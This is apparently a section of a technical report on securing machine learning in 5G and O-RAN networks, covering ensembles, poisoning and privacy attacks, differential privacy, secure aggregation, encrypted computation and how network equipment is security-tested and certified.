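An ensemble takes a vote among several models, so an attacker has to fool most of them. But models trained for the same task often share weaknesses, which is why an attack prepared on a substitute model can also work on the victim. In Gajjar and colleagues' tests, universal patterns from four different substitute designs all reduced the victim's accuracy. An attacker who knew about an ensemble could prepare a pattern on several substitutes at once.

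Random forests, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees, have had mixed results. In Apruzzese and colleagues' modulation test, a random forest withstood noise better than a neural network, although strong noise made both fail. Without an attack, the random forest was 82% accurate, compared with 72% for the neural network. The traffic classifier that the attacker fooled was also a random forest.

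Ensembles take time as well. Chiejina and colleagues measured how long each step of a decision took:

| Step | Spectrogram version | Performance-measurement version |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data from the base station | 272.0 ms | 52.39 ms |
| Forward it for processing | 132.7 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Process and store it | 97.0 ms | 1.07 ms |
| Run the model | 44.0 ms | 2.35 ms |
| Send the decision | 0.03 ms | 0.01 ms |
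| Total | 545.7 ms | 55.84 ms |

If 15 models of the same size ran one after another, the spectrogram version would need about 1.16 seconds, more than the one second allowed for near-real-time control. The other version would need only about 89 milliseconds. Running the models in parallel would save time but require more processors. Adversarial training and distillation avoid this problem because they add computation during training, so the deployed model runs as fast as an undefended one of the same size.

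### The energy cost of a defence

Researchers have usually reported how long defences take but not how much energy they use. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, measured the energy use of an ensemble designed to resist poisoning. The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned record can therefore influence only one model, but an input altered at run time reaches all of them, so the method's main guarantee doesn't apply to evasion.

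The researchers used 60,000 small photographs instead of network data. With 15 parts, the ensemble stayed around 80% accurate as they poisoned more of the data. With 500 parts, each model had too little data to learn from, and accuracy was only about 50%. The larger ensemble also used over 200 watt-hours more energy, an increase of more than 10%. The share of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use, as expected, because the method processes every record in the same way.

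This compares two sizes of the same defence, so it doesn't measure the extra energy needed to defend an unprotected model. An extra 200 watt-hours is little for one training run, about what a one-kilowatt heater uses in 12 minutes. It would matter more if an operator trained a separate ensemble for each of 1,000 sites every day, which would add 200 kilowatt-hours a day. Running all the models for every decision would use additional energy.

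The size of the training set gives a rough estimate of the computation needed to defend against evasion. Gajjar and colleagues' adversarial training used eight times as many spectrograms as the original set, so each pass through the data would take about eight times as much computation, plus whatever is needed to generate the altered examples. An operator would need this extra computation each time it retrains the model, which could make frequent updates less attractive.

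Losada and colleagues also point out that energy use can help attackers. If a defence has a recognisable pattern of power consumption, attackers may be able to tell that it is running and switch to a method it doesn't cover. They might also try to make the network waste as much energy as possible. This would be a particular problem for an energy-saving application, because the defence could use up part of the energy the application was meant to save.

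### Falling back to fixed rules

If an input check raises an alarm, the network can still make decisions by temporarily ignoring the model and following a fixed rule. In the interference example, the base station could adapt its coding to the measured conditions regardless of what the xApp reported. It might lose some speed when there was no jammer, but an attacker could no longer make it use fast coding on a jammed link.

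Falling back to a simple rule makes sense when an attacked model performs worse than the rule would. Balakrishnan and colleagues' xApp improved the coverage rate by an average of 54%. If that improvement is relative to a simple rule with a rate of 100, the model normally achieves 154. An attack that halves this rate leaves 77, so the operator would do better with the rule. But the rule may also depend on measurements that the attacker can falsify, so the researchers also attacked a rule-based method for comparison.

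An attacker who knows about the switch between the two might send obviously false data to trigger alarms and keep the network on the slower rule. This is less harmful than controlling the model's decisions, but it removes the model's benefit. The operator could limit the fallback to the affected cell, so that one malicious device couldn't switch off the model across a whole city. None of the experiments described above tested an automatic switch like this, so there is no measurement of how much it would reduce performance on normal inputs.

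### What the standards require

O-RAN's mandatory controls include adversarial training and model ensembles, which help defend against inputs altered to fool a trained model. None of the four key issues in 3GPP's Release 19 study of machine learning in the 5G core concerns such inputs.

Chiejina and colleagues used adversarial training, but their spectrogram model still failed under attack, so requiring the technique by name isn't enough. A useful requirement would specify which inputs an attacker can change and by how much, how accurate the model must remain, and how quickly it must produce an output. It would also include tests by an attacker who knows about the defence.

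The inputs an attacker can falsify depend on the application. A phone can falsify its position, for example, but not the delay budget of a slice. *Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation* (2025) offers a method and a tool for assessing such risks for a particular use of machine learning in O-RAN. An operator could use such an assessment to decide which inputs to verify or remove, and which decisions to leave to a fixed rule.

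## Keeping private information from leaking through training and models

An attacker who never alters a model's data or inputs may still use the model to learn about the people whose data trained it. Federated learning keeps the southern NWDAF's trip records in the south, but the updates that the NWDAF sends out, the finished model and its forecasts all depend on those records. Operators can add noise to hide each person's contribution, let the server see only the total of several updates, or compute on encrypted data.

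### Working backwards from an update

A simple model shows how an update can reveal a record. Suppose the model multiplies each input *x*ⱼ by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a forecast *p*. If the correct answer is *y* and the error is (*p* − *y*)²/2, the gradient is (*p* − *y*)*x*ⱼ for each weight and (*p* − *y*) for the constant. Anyone who sees these gradients can divide each weight's gradient by the constant's to get *x*ⱼ. For example, if the gradients are 6 and 14 for two weights and 2 for the constant, the inputs were 3 and 7.

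For a larger network, an attacker can invent a record, calculate the gradient it would produce, and adjust the record until its gradient matches the real one. This method is called gradient inversion. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work by Zhu and others that reconstructed training data almost perfectly from shallow networks.

In federated averaging, clients usually take several training steps before sending an update, which makes it harder to reconstruct records from the update. But *AGIC* (2022) describes an attack that works on updates made after eight steps and reconstructs records five times faster than the only comparable earlier attack.

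The method also works on location data. Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps*, studied phones that jointly train a model to predict mobile network quality by location. A server that follows the training procedure but examines the updates can infer the average location of the measurements behind each one, and can roughly trace a phone's path from a series of them. Their defences include choosing each batch of measurements to mislead the server and combining updates from users who travel in different places. *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) presents an attack that accurately recovers the original locations from gradients.

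The risk is greatest when each client is one person's phone. An update from the southern NWDAF combines 30,000 trips by many customers, so an average location would reveal little about any one customer. An update based on only a few new trips would reveal much more.

Vertical training can leak the labels. Suppose the northern NWDAF and the navigation company train a model to predict whether a customer will go to the stadium. For each customer, the NWDAF sends the company a gradient proportional to *p* − *y*, where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the customer went and 0 if not. Because *p* − *y* is negative for customers who went and positive for the others, the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions. In a simple model, the company could use this to separate the groups, and it could tell which group was which if it knew whether just one customer had gone.

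3GPP's authorisation rules for joint training are meant to keep unauthorised servers from inferring a client's data, but they don't stop an authorised server from doing so.

### Finding out whether someone's records were used

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data contributed to a result. Learning this can be harmful in itself if, for example, the data covers only visitors to a clinic.

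Guan, Cretu and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, attacked counts of how many people visited each area in each period. One of their two datasets came from call detail records, which mobile operators keep about their customers' calls. The attacker knows some of the places the target visited and sees the published counts, but has no other real person's movements. The attack has four steps:

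1. Estimate general patterns of movement from the published counts.
2. Invent people who move in similar ways.
3. Produce many sets of counts from the invented people, with the target added to half of them, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart.
4. Apply the classifier to the real counts.

The researchers measured the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random person in the data than to a random person outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. When the counts covered 1,000 people, the AUC was 0.99.

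This is a problem for an operator that shares hourly counts per district with roaming partners and considers them anonymous. Counts covering a million customers would be harder to attack, because each person affects them less. The attacker may also need data covering a long period. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (2023) tested an older version of the attack on 305 days of Afghan mobile phone data, but left out two one-week datasets because they were too short to train the attack.

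These experiments attacked published counts. *Where have you been?* (2023) describes similar attacks on a trained model that recommends places to visit. To test whether the model was trained on a particular trip, the attacker trains 64 models with that trip and 64 without it, then checks which group behaves more like the real model. Another attack queries the model repeatedly to extract sequences of places from its training data. A mobility forecasting model also predicts a person's next location, so it could be vulnerable to the same attacks, but the operator would have to test its own model to find out.

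### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be a procedure that includes some randomness, such as training a model with added noise. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + δ.

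A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer's record is in the data. If δ is zero, seeing the result can raise that probability to at most 52.5% with ε = 0.1, 73% with ε = 1 and 99.3% with ε = 5.

The other parameter, δ, allows a small probability that the first limit doesn't hold. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of customers. With a million customers and δ = 10⁻⁶, a procedure that published each customer's full record with probability one in a million would meet the definition but would expose one person on average.

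What counts as one record matters as much as ε. Guan and colleagues distinguish between protecting a single visit, all of a person's visits in a day, and everything that person contributed. A common method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the counts in total. Suppose an operator publishes hourly counts for 30 days, and each customer appears in at most one area per hour. With ε = 1, the average error in each count would be:

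| What the noise protects | Δ | Average error | Share of a count of 100 | Share of a count of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visit | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| One customer's day | 24 | 24 | 24% | 0.24% |
| One customer's month | 720 | 720 | 720% | 7.2% |

Noise that protects a customer's whole month of visits would make the count for the quiet business park useless, but the stadium's count would still be fairly accurate. The operator could reduce the noise by using at most 40 visits per customer, although it would lose the data from any additional visits.

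Protecting only single visits requires much less noise, but it didn't stop the attack by Guan and colleagues, which still had an AUC above 0.9 with ε = 1 for each visit. On the call records, the attack reached 0.84 even when the attacker knew only a random 10% of the target's visits. The protection weakens with each visit, so a customer who appears in 200 counts has a combined guarantee of only ε = 200, which gives practically no protection. The researchers conclude that protection is effective only when it covers a person's whole day or whole record, and that this isn't yet common practice.

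An operator can add the noise at several points:

- **On the phone or at the client**, before anything leaves it. The server never sees exact data, but the noise adds up. If 10,000 phones each add the amount of noise that the operator would otherwise add once to their total, the typical error is √10,000 = 100 times larger.
- **During training.** The MTLF limits the size of each customer's contribution to the gradient, adds up the contributions and adds noise before it updates the model. Someone who steals the model then gets the same protection as someone who only sees its forecasts.
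- **In the results.** The NWDAF adds noise to its statistics or forecasts. This is simple, but the model and its updates remain unprotected.

Privacy loss also accumulates each time a model is retrained. If an operator retrains its model every day on the same customers' data with ε = 1, the combined guarantee after 30 days may be as weak as ε = 30. Differential privacy protects individual records but not company secrets, so a competitor could still learn from an accurate forecast that the cells around a stadium are close to capacity.

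There is less evidence about how much accuracy a 5G model would lose with differential privacy. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017), the first formal study of membership inference on location counts, found differential privacy generally effective but with "a non-negligible reduction in utility". Erdal and colleagues report that 5G clients also add noise to protect their data in the blockchain design by Liu and others, but they give no accuracy figures for it. In 2020, Isaksson and Norrman considered differential privacy unready for practical use in federated learning. An operator that wants differential privacy from a vendor would have to specify ε, δ and what counts as a record, and measure the accuracy loss on its own model.

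### Secure aggregation

In federated learning, the server needs the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates. Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the sum. Suppose the operator adds a western NWDAF, so the northern server now has three clients. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. The southern and eastern NWDAFs agree on 10, the southern and western on 3, and the eastern and western on 6:

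| Client | Update | Calculation | Value sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | 4 | 4 + 10 + 3 | 17 |
| Eastern | 7 | 7 − 10 + 6 | 3 |
| Western | 5 | 5 − 3 − 6 | −4 |

The server adds 17, 3 and −4 to get 16, which is also the sum of 4, 7 and 5. It doesn't learn which client contributed what. In practice, the clients calculate with remainders after division by a large number. If that number were 100, the western NWDAF would send 96 instead of −4, and the total of 116 would still leave a remainder of 16. With masks chosen at random from 0 to 99, every value a client might send is equally likely, so the value reveals nothing by itself.

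Isaksson and Norrman designed a version for the NWDAF. Each pair of clients uses the operator's certificates to set up a shared secret, and the NWDAF relays their messages without being able to obtain it. From this secret and the number of the training round, both clients generate the same mask for every parameter. They reject any round number that has already been used. If the southern NWDAF reused its masks and sent 17 in one round and 19 in the next, the server could calculate that the southern NWDAF's update had risen by 2. The scheme also masks how many records each client trained on, because that number could reveal something about the data.

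The masks don't affect the model's accuracy, but setting them up takes work. Three clients need three shared secrets, 50 need 1,225 and 1,000 base stations need almost 500,000. Clients can keep the secrets for later rounds, so the setup work falls as training continues. Isaksson and Norrman based their scheme on an earlier protocol by Bonawitz and others, and calculated that theirs would add less traffic.

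Part of the saving comes from having no way to recover when a client drops out. If the western NWDAF disconnects before sending its value, the server gets 17 + 3 = 20 instead of 11, the sum of the remaining updates, because the masks 3 and 6 no longer cancel. Isaksson and Norrman accept this risk because core and radio equipment disconnects less often than phones. The server could repeat the round without the missing client.

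Bonawitz and others instead let the remaining clients help the server reconstruct the missing client's masks, so it can subtract 9 from 20. But if the western NWDAF was only slow, its −4 may still arrive, and the server could then add 9 and read the update, 5. To prevent this, their protocol gives each client an additional mask of its own. For any one client, the server can recover either that mask or the shared ones, but not both.

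Clients can also collude with the server. If the eastern NWDAF reveals its masks and its update, the server learns that the other two updates add up to 9, but not that they are 4 and 5. If the western NWDAF does the same, the server can subtract 7 and 5 from 16 to get the southern update. No method that reveals the exact sum can prevent this.

With only two clients, one can work out the other's update without the server's help. If the southern NWDAF knows the average and how the server weighted it, it can subtract its own share to get the eastern NWDAF's update. Isaksson and Norrman suggest that clients refuse to join groups below a minimum size, which would rule out secure aggregation for many small operators.

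Secure aggregation hides the clients' updates but not the model they produce, so membership inference may still work on that model. Clients can reduce this risk by each adding a little noise to their updates before masking them. The server then sees only a total with enough noise for differential privacy, and the error is much smaller than if every client had added that much noise on its own.

### Computing on encrypted data

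Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted values without decrypting them. For example, the server could add the encrypted forms of 4, 7 and 5 to get an encrypted 16. Only the holder of the private key can read the result. Zhou and Ansari, whose work Erdal and colleagues review, proposed this for federated learning between NWDAFs, with a new entity to generate and distribute the keys. The key holder must not collude with the server, which could use the private key to decrypt individual updates.

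Some homomorphic encryption schemes support only addition or only multiplication on encrypted data, while fully homomorphic encryption supports any calculation. *Research Report on Data Privacy-Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (Adharapurapu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines how xApps and rApps could use fully homomorphic encryption. A base station would encrypt its measurements, the application would run its model on the encrypted measurements, and the base station would decrypt the result. The model has to use polynomials in place of some of its usual functions, which may make it less accurate.

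The report estimates that data grows to 100 to 1,000 times its original size for large computations. A 200-byte measurement report could therefore grow to between 20,000 and 200,000 bytes. The keys the application needs for its calculations can take up hundreds of megabytes, sometimes gigabytes. Schemes that allow only a limited number of steps run 100 to 1,000 times faster than fully homomorphic ones, so they are more realistic for a small model. The report presents its contributors' research and doesn't set O-RAN requirements.

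Functional encryption gives the application a key that reveals the result of one calculation on the data, but not the data itself. *ZT-RIC* (Lin, Bhargav and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an xApp that detects jammers. A base station encrypts its measurements before sending them to the near-real-time RIC. A trusted key centre gives the xApp one key for each neuron in the first layer of its neural network, which lets the xApp compute that neuron's weighted sum of the measurements. The xApp then runs the rest of the network on these unencrypted sums.

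The method handles only whole numbers, so the researchers rounded the measurements and weights to values from 0 to 255. Accuracy stayed at about 98%. The full loop from measurement to decision took 0.109 seconds with 25 inputs, 0.244 with 50 and 0.527 with 100. These times are short enough for decisions made once a second, but not for decisions needed within 10 milliseconds. For comparison, the unencrypted interference xApp that Chiejina and colleagues timed took about 0.056 seconds with 60 inputs. The prototype encrypted the data inside the RIC instead of at the base station, so it did not protect the data on E2, and the tests did not measure the overhead of sending encrypted data over E2.

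The privacy claim depends on the xApp having fewer sums than there are inputs. With 50 inputs and 30 sums, Lin and colleagues calculate that 256²⁰ different sets of measurements would fit. But they let 20 of the inputs take any value from 0 to 255 without checking that the other 30 are also whole numbers in that range, which they usually wouldn't be. For example, if *x* and *y* are single digits and *x* + 10*y* = 37, then *x* must be 7 and *y* 3, even though there is only one equation for two unknowns.

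The 50 inputs contain at most 50 × 8 = 400 bits of information, and the 30 sums can hold about 650, so the sums could contain enough information to identify every measurement. How easily an xApp could recover the measurements depends on the weights, and the researchers didn't report trying such an attack.

Alimohammadi and colleagues classify ZT-RIC as protecting confidentiality rather than checking whether measurements are genuine. Its encryption also makes it easy to change a measurement without being able to read it. Each encrypted measurement has the form *h*ʳ · *g*ˣ, where *x* is the measurement and *h*ʳ hides it. An xApp that can write to the shared store could multiply this by *g*⁵, and the victim would then calculate with *x* + 5. The xApp could add a prepared evasion pattern in the same way.

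### The proposal for roaming data

Solution 14 in 3GPP's TR 33.738 would have used secure multi-party computation when a visited network collects data from several home operators, so that they could produce a joint result without revealing their inputs. It would have added a Data Privacy Computing Function (DPCF) to each home network:

1. The visited network's NWDAF gets a token from each home network's NRF that specifies the type of data it may receive.
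2. It sends each home network's NWDAF a request with a priority number.
3. Each home NWDAF checks the request, collects the data and passes it to its own DPCF.
4. The DPCF with the higher priority starts the joint computation with the other one.
5. Both send the processed data to the visited network's NWDAF.

The study doesn't specify exactly what the DPCFs would compute, but counting subscribers illustrates the principle. Suppose one home operator has 120 subscribers near the stadium and the other has 80. The first operator splits 120 into 500 and −380 and sends the −380 to the second. The second splits 80 into 30 and 50 and sends the 30 to the first. The first operator's DPCF then has 500 + 30 = 530, and the second's has 50 − 380 = −330. The visited network adds these totals to get 200 without learning either operator's subscriber count.

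This would also have helped with combining data anonymised in different ways, which can be difficult. According to 3GPP's evaluation, the solution meets the need when data comes from several operators, but requires a new network function and an agreed computation method. The evaluation contains no measurements of delay or traffic.

The conclusions don't mention solution 14. China Mobile's January 2023 contribution, *Evaluation and EN resolving for solution #14*, left open whether the new interface was necessary and how the procedure would fit the network architecture. Both questions were still open in the September edition of the study. These questions may have counted against the proposal, especially since the approach 3GPP chose, in which each operator restricts or anonymises its own data, needs no new function.

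### Checking updates that the server can't see

Secure aggregation protects even a client that sends a poisoned update, because it hides the individual updates that robust aggregation needs. In Isaksson and Norrman's scheme, the server also can't tell whether a client has exaggerated its number of training records.

One way around this is for each client to prove that its update is within a size limit, using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The client first sends a commitment, a value that fixes its update without disclosing it. It then proves that the committed update is within the limit and that its masked message contains the same update. The server checks the proofs and adds up the messages.

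If a client fails the check, the server must leave out its message, so the remaining masks no longer cancel. The protocol therefore needs a way to recover from dropouts even if no client disconnects.

Erdal and colleagues compare several designs that combine privacy with checks on the updates:

| Design | How it checks the updates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Clients prove to a single server that their updates are valid | The proofs make it slower than designs with two servers |
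| EIFFeL | The server checks hidden updates and leaves invalid ones out of the total | It also needs costly proofs |
| ELSA | Two servers jointly check the size of each update | The two servers must not collude |
| Byzantine-resilient learning on low-bandwidth networks | Clients exchange secret pieces of their updates and use them to measure how far apart the updates are | Clients must communicate with one another |

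The survey describes these overheads in words, without giving times or amounts of data, so an operator can't use it to work out whether a design would suit an NWDAF. An operator using ELSA would also have to decide who runs the second server, because a single intruder or employee might gain access to both servers if the same operator ran them.

A valid proof gives about the same protection as clipping, which the server can't apply to updates it can't see. It doesn't show that the client trained honestly. A hostile client can still push the model a little in every round, and the proof wouldn't expose a small backdoor.

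The server could also combine clients in groups. With 50 clients in ten groups of five, it would obtain ten group averages and could take their median. Four hostile clients could corrupt at most four groups, leaving most of the averages uncorrupted. Five hostile clients in different groups could corrupt half the averages, whereas the median of 50 visible updates could withstand 24 hostile clients. Smaller groups would make poisoning easier to detect but hide each client less well. An operator with three NWDAFs has too few for this method.

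A trusted execution environment would make the groups unnecessary. The server's program could decrypt the updates inside protected memory, calculate a median and release only the result. The clients would have to trust the hardware and the program, and use attestation to check that the approved version was running.

An operator that owns the server and all the clients may reasonably choose to inspect the updates, since it already holds the records behind them. However, inspection could let an intruder in the server learn more. Competing operators that train together have more to hide from each other and less reason to trust the updates they receive. Isaksson and Norrman's scheme doesn't cover that case, because its clients rely on certificates from a single operator.

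## Testing and certifying machine learning in networks

An operator that pays for a robust model needs a way to check that it has received one. For ordinary network equipment, independent laboratories run tests that 3GPP writes. In October 2020, Suomalainen and colleagues suggested that this approach might also work for machine learning products, but no assurance specification for them existed. 3GPP approved one for the NWDAF eight months later. That specification covers the software around the models, so an NWDAF could pass every test and still produce forecasts from a poisoned model.

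### How laboratories test network equipment

3GPP calls its test documents Security Assurance Specifications (SCAS). Nair (2024) explains in *SCAS* how the SA3 working group writes them. The group describes the product, lists the assets that need protection and works out how an attacker could misuse them. It then derives requirements and test cases from these threats. Each function of the 5G core has its own specification. A general catalogue, TS 33.117, contains tests that apply to several kinds of product.

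The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, uses these tests in its Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). Version 3.0 of the framework, GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), sets out these steps:

1. The vendor defines how it develops and maintains its products securely, and signs a claim that its processes meet the NESAS requirements.
2. Independent auditors study the documentation and normally visit the vendor. A vendor that misses a single requirement fails the audit.
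3. The vendor builds a product using these processes and collects evidence that it followed them.
4. A test laboratory checks the evidence and runs the 3GPP tests on the product.
5. The laboratory gives its report to the vendor, which can pass it on to operators.

The vendor chooses and hires the laboratory, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit it, GSMA requires laboratories to hold accreditation to ISO 17025, an international standard for testing competence, and the report must contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. The scheme is in active use, and NCC Group (2026), a security company, renewed its status as a NESAS auditor in June.

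NESAS does not certify vendors or products, even when the report is good, but a government agency or other body that runs a scheme based on NESAS can add certification. Nair reports that the EU has brought the 3GPP and GSMA documents into its certification framework, and that India bases its national requirements on the 3GPP tests.

NESAS also assesses only vendors and their equipment, not how an operator designs, configures or runs its network. GSMA acknowledges that no evaluation can guarantee that equipment is free of backdoors or malware. GSMA is referring to hidden functions in software, but the same caution applies to a backdoor in a model, which is harder to find because it consists of ordinary-looking parameters.

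### What the NWDAF tests examine

The specification for the NWDAF is TS 33.521. ETSI's *5G; 5G Security Assurance Specification (SCAS); Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF)* (2024) reproduces version 18.0.0, and 3GPP has since issued version 19.0.0. The 2024 text contains only one test case written specifically for the NWDAF, which covers the risk that someone with access to analytics could combine data from several sources and learn private facts about a subscriber.

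The tester follows the vendor's instructions to create an account, retrieves some analytics and checks that the account does not reveal any subscriber's permanent identifier. A screenshot can serve as evidence. The test is much narrower than the requirement behind it, which calls for measures against privacy violations from combining data. An NWDAF that hid the identifier but showed every cell the subscriber had visited could pass. The test doesn't include a membership inference attack.

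The specification also applies the catalogue's robustness tests to the NWDAF's service interface. In fuzz testing, a program sends large numbers of malformed messages to see whether the software crashes or misbehaves. The messages use the interface's protocols, TCP and HTTP/2, and its data format, JSON. They could include a movement record with a missing bracket, but not a well-formed record of a trip that never happened.

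For everything else, TS 33.521 relies on the general catalogue, which 3GPP (2025) updated to version 19.1.0 in March 2025:

| Subject of the test | Problem it can reveal | Source of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics results | An account shows a permanent subscriber identifier | Written for the NWDAF |
| Malformed messages | The service interface crashes or misbehaves | General catalogue, with protocols chosen for the NWDAF |
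| Data in storage and transfer | Protection is missing or weak | General catalogue |
| Access to personal data | The product keeps no record of who looked at it | General catalogue |
| Operating system and web server | Settings leave the product exposed | General catalogue |
| Ports and known vulnerabilities | Unneeded services are running, or the software has a published flaw | General catalogue |

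These tests matter for machine learning too, because an intruder who exploits a known flaw in the web server may be able to replace the model. But none of the NWDAF-specific provisions requires the tester to train a model, alter its inputs or measure its errors.

### A poisoned model in a product that passed

Suppose vendor A's NWDAF has passed all of these tests and the operator installs it in the northern region, which has 1,000 cells. The model forecasts how many phones each cell will serve in each hour of the week, 168,000 forecasts in all. A forecast counts as correct if it is within 20% of the actual number. The model gets 126,000 right, or 75%.

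An attacker now sends 400 phones to the quiet business park for three hours every Friday evening, when the cell there normally serves about 100. After two months, the model predicts 500 phones for those hours. These forecasts are correct while the attacker keeps sending the phones. When the attacker stays away one Friday, the operator has reserved capacity for 400 phones that don't arrive, but the three wrong forecasts lower the model's accuracy only from 75% to 74.998%.

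The NWDAF's ports stay closed, its connections encrypted and its subscribers' identifiers hidden throughout the attack, so checking these protections wouldn't reveal it. The standard accuracy report wouldn't help much either, because 3GPP defines it using overall totals. The operator would have to break the figures down by cell and hour to notice the problem at the business park.

A laboratory cannot test a model that the operator trains after installing the product. Each NESAS report applies to one release of the product, and retraining changes the model's parameters without changing the software release, so the report stays valid even if the operator retrains every week. The laboratory can test how the product's training process responds to poisoned data, but the operator has to test each model that the process produces.

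### Checks during a model's life

3GPP has a separate specification, TS 28.105, for managing models from training to use. Taksande and colleagues, who cite version 19.2.0 of March 2025, list five activities: training, testing, emulation, deployment and inference. Release 19 extended this management to federated learning, reinforcement learning and other methods.

The operator would first have the mobility forecasting model trained on past movements and then tested on data it had not learned from. The model would then run in emulation, a simulated environment where a bad forecast couldn't take capacity from real users. If the results were good enough, the operator would deploy the model and monitor its forecasts. If performance fell, the operator could have the model retrained and repeat the cycle.

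This gives the operator several places to stop a poisoned model, but ordinary testing may miss the poisoning. If the operator sets aside every tenth record from the same two months for testing, the test data contains the convoy too, and the model scores well. Emulation based on those records has the same weakness. The operator would need test data from a period or source the attacker couldn't influence, or would have to add a known attack itself.

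3GPP doesn't specify how well a model must perform to pass. The party that requests training can state the performance it expects, so the operator can set a threshold through its management system or accept the vendor's. An operator that asks only for 75% accuracy has no grounds to reject the model in the example. 3GPP's Release 18 study TR 28.908 also considers explainability, fairness and robustness as measures of trustworthiness, but it isn't binding.

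### Requirements written for AI in general

ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems, TS 104 223, in April 2025, followed by a European Standard, EN 304 223 (version 2.1.1, December 2025). The requirements follow 13 principles and cover a system from design to end of life. Developers have to test models before release and treat a major update as a new version that needs its own security testing. They also have to publish hashes of the model components they share, which would help an AnLF detect a replaced mobility model. 3GPP's own rules for model storage don't require published hashes.

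EN 304 223 doesn't specify how many phones an attacker may control or how accurate a forecast must remain. It is also unclear whether routine weekly retraining counts as a major update. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A more specific ETSI report on telecom covers attacks on anomaly detection, predictive maintenance and self-healing networks, among other uses, and could help testers choose which attacks to try.

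O-RAN's security group publishes test specifications alongside its requirements. The group requires models to be robust, but the result of a robustness test depends on which attack the tester chooses and how strong that attack is.

GSMA's *NESAS Security Assurance Specification Development Requirements* (2023) calls for testable requirements that laboratories can apply in practice and judge consistently. A specification for machine learning models doesn't have to come from 3GPP, because GSMA has widened its framework to let other standards bodies write assurance specifications. ETSI or the O-RAN Alliance could therefore propose one, if it defined the attacks, data and pass marks for the tests.

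Unlike all of these, the EU AI Act of 2024 is law. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must address data poisoning, model poisoning, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act sets no minimum.

These duties may apply to few network models. The high-risk category includes safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. According to the Act's recitals, these are components that protect the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety, such as fire alarm controls in a data centre. Components intended only for cybersecurity don't count. A forecast used to plan capacity and a model that only detects hijacked phones would therefore probably fall outside the category. Under the original text, the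 duties apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### What a useful test would report

Suomalainen and colleagues suggested assessing robust algorithms by the amount, quality and freshness of the malicious samples used to test them. For defences that monitor a model, they suggested counting false alarms and missed attacks, and measuring the time to detection. They cite a study of security systems for internet domain names in which most of those using machine learning took hours or days to detect threats.

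A report on the mobility model could include these measurements:

| Measure | Example for the mobility forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | Share of correct forecasts with and without the defence, to show what the defence costs |
| Error under a stated attack | Excess in the business park forecast after 400 phones visit every Friday for two months |
| Detection rate | Share of poisoned counts that raise an alarm |
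| False alarm rate | Share of genuine counts that raise an alarm |
| Recovery time | Time from the first false visit until a clean model is running |
| Overhead | Extra time and energy for training and for each forecast |

The detection figures are easy to misread because attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned counts and raises an alarm on 1% of genuine ones. In a laboratory where half the counts are poisoned, 99% of its alarms are correct. The northern region's 1,000 cells produce 7,000 evening counts a week. If one of those counts is poisoned, the detector raises about 70 false alarms that week, and only about one alarm in 75 is correct. An operator may soon stop investigating alarms. The report should therefore give both error rates and estimate the number of alarms in a network of realistic size.

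Recovery time depends on when measurement starts. The drift monitor described earlier raises its alarm in the fifth week of a slow attack. If the operator then needs three days to investigate and two to retrain and test the model, a vendor could advertise a recovery time of five days, even though the network would have been learning from false visitors for about five weeks.

The number of attempts matters as well. If a laboratory tries an attack *n* times and it never succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as

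1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at a 95% confidence level. That is 14% after 20 attempts and 1% after 300. The calculation assumes independent attempts at the same attack, so even 300 failures say little about a different one. Suomalainen and colleagues make a similar point about detection rates, which describe past attacks and don't guarantee protection against new ones. They also warn that some attacks on live networks go unnoticed, so an operator's count of incidents may be too low.

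### Whether to standardise the algorithms

3GPP left countermeasures against poisoning to vendors, reasoning that the effects depend on the algorithm. In *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks*, Ericsson similarly argues that risks differ between deployments and that each deployment needs its own controls. It notes that researchers are still working on attacks specific to machine learning and on defences against them, and warns policymakers that too much regulation could slow innovation.

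The experiments on deceptive inputs partly support this position. Defensive distillation appeared to work very well in one O-RAN study but achieved little in two others. If 3GPP had mandated it after the first result, vendors would have had to build in a weak defence and might have had to keep it for years. A single standard algorithm would also give every network the same weaknesses, and attackers could study it in advance. Secrecy is a less convincing argument, because Suomalainen and colleagues point out that well-funded attackers may be able to buy the same software as the operator and practise attacks on it.

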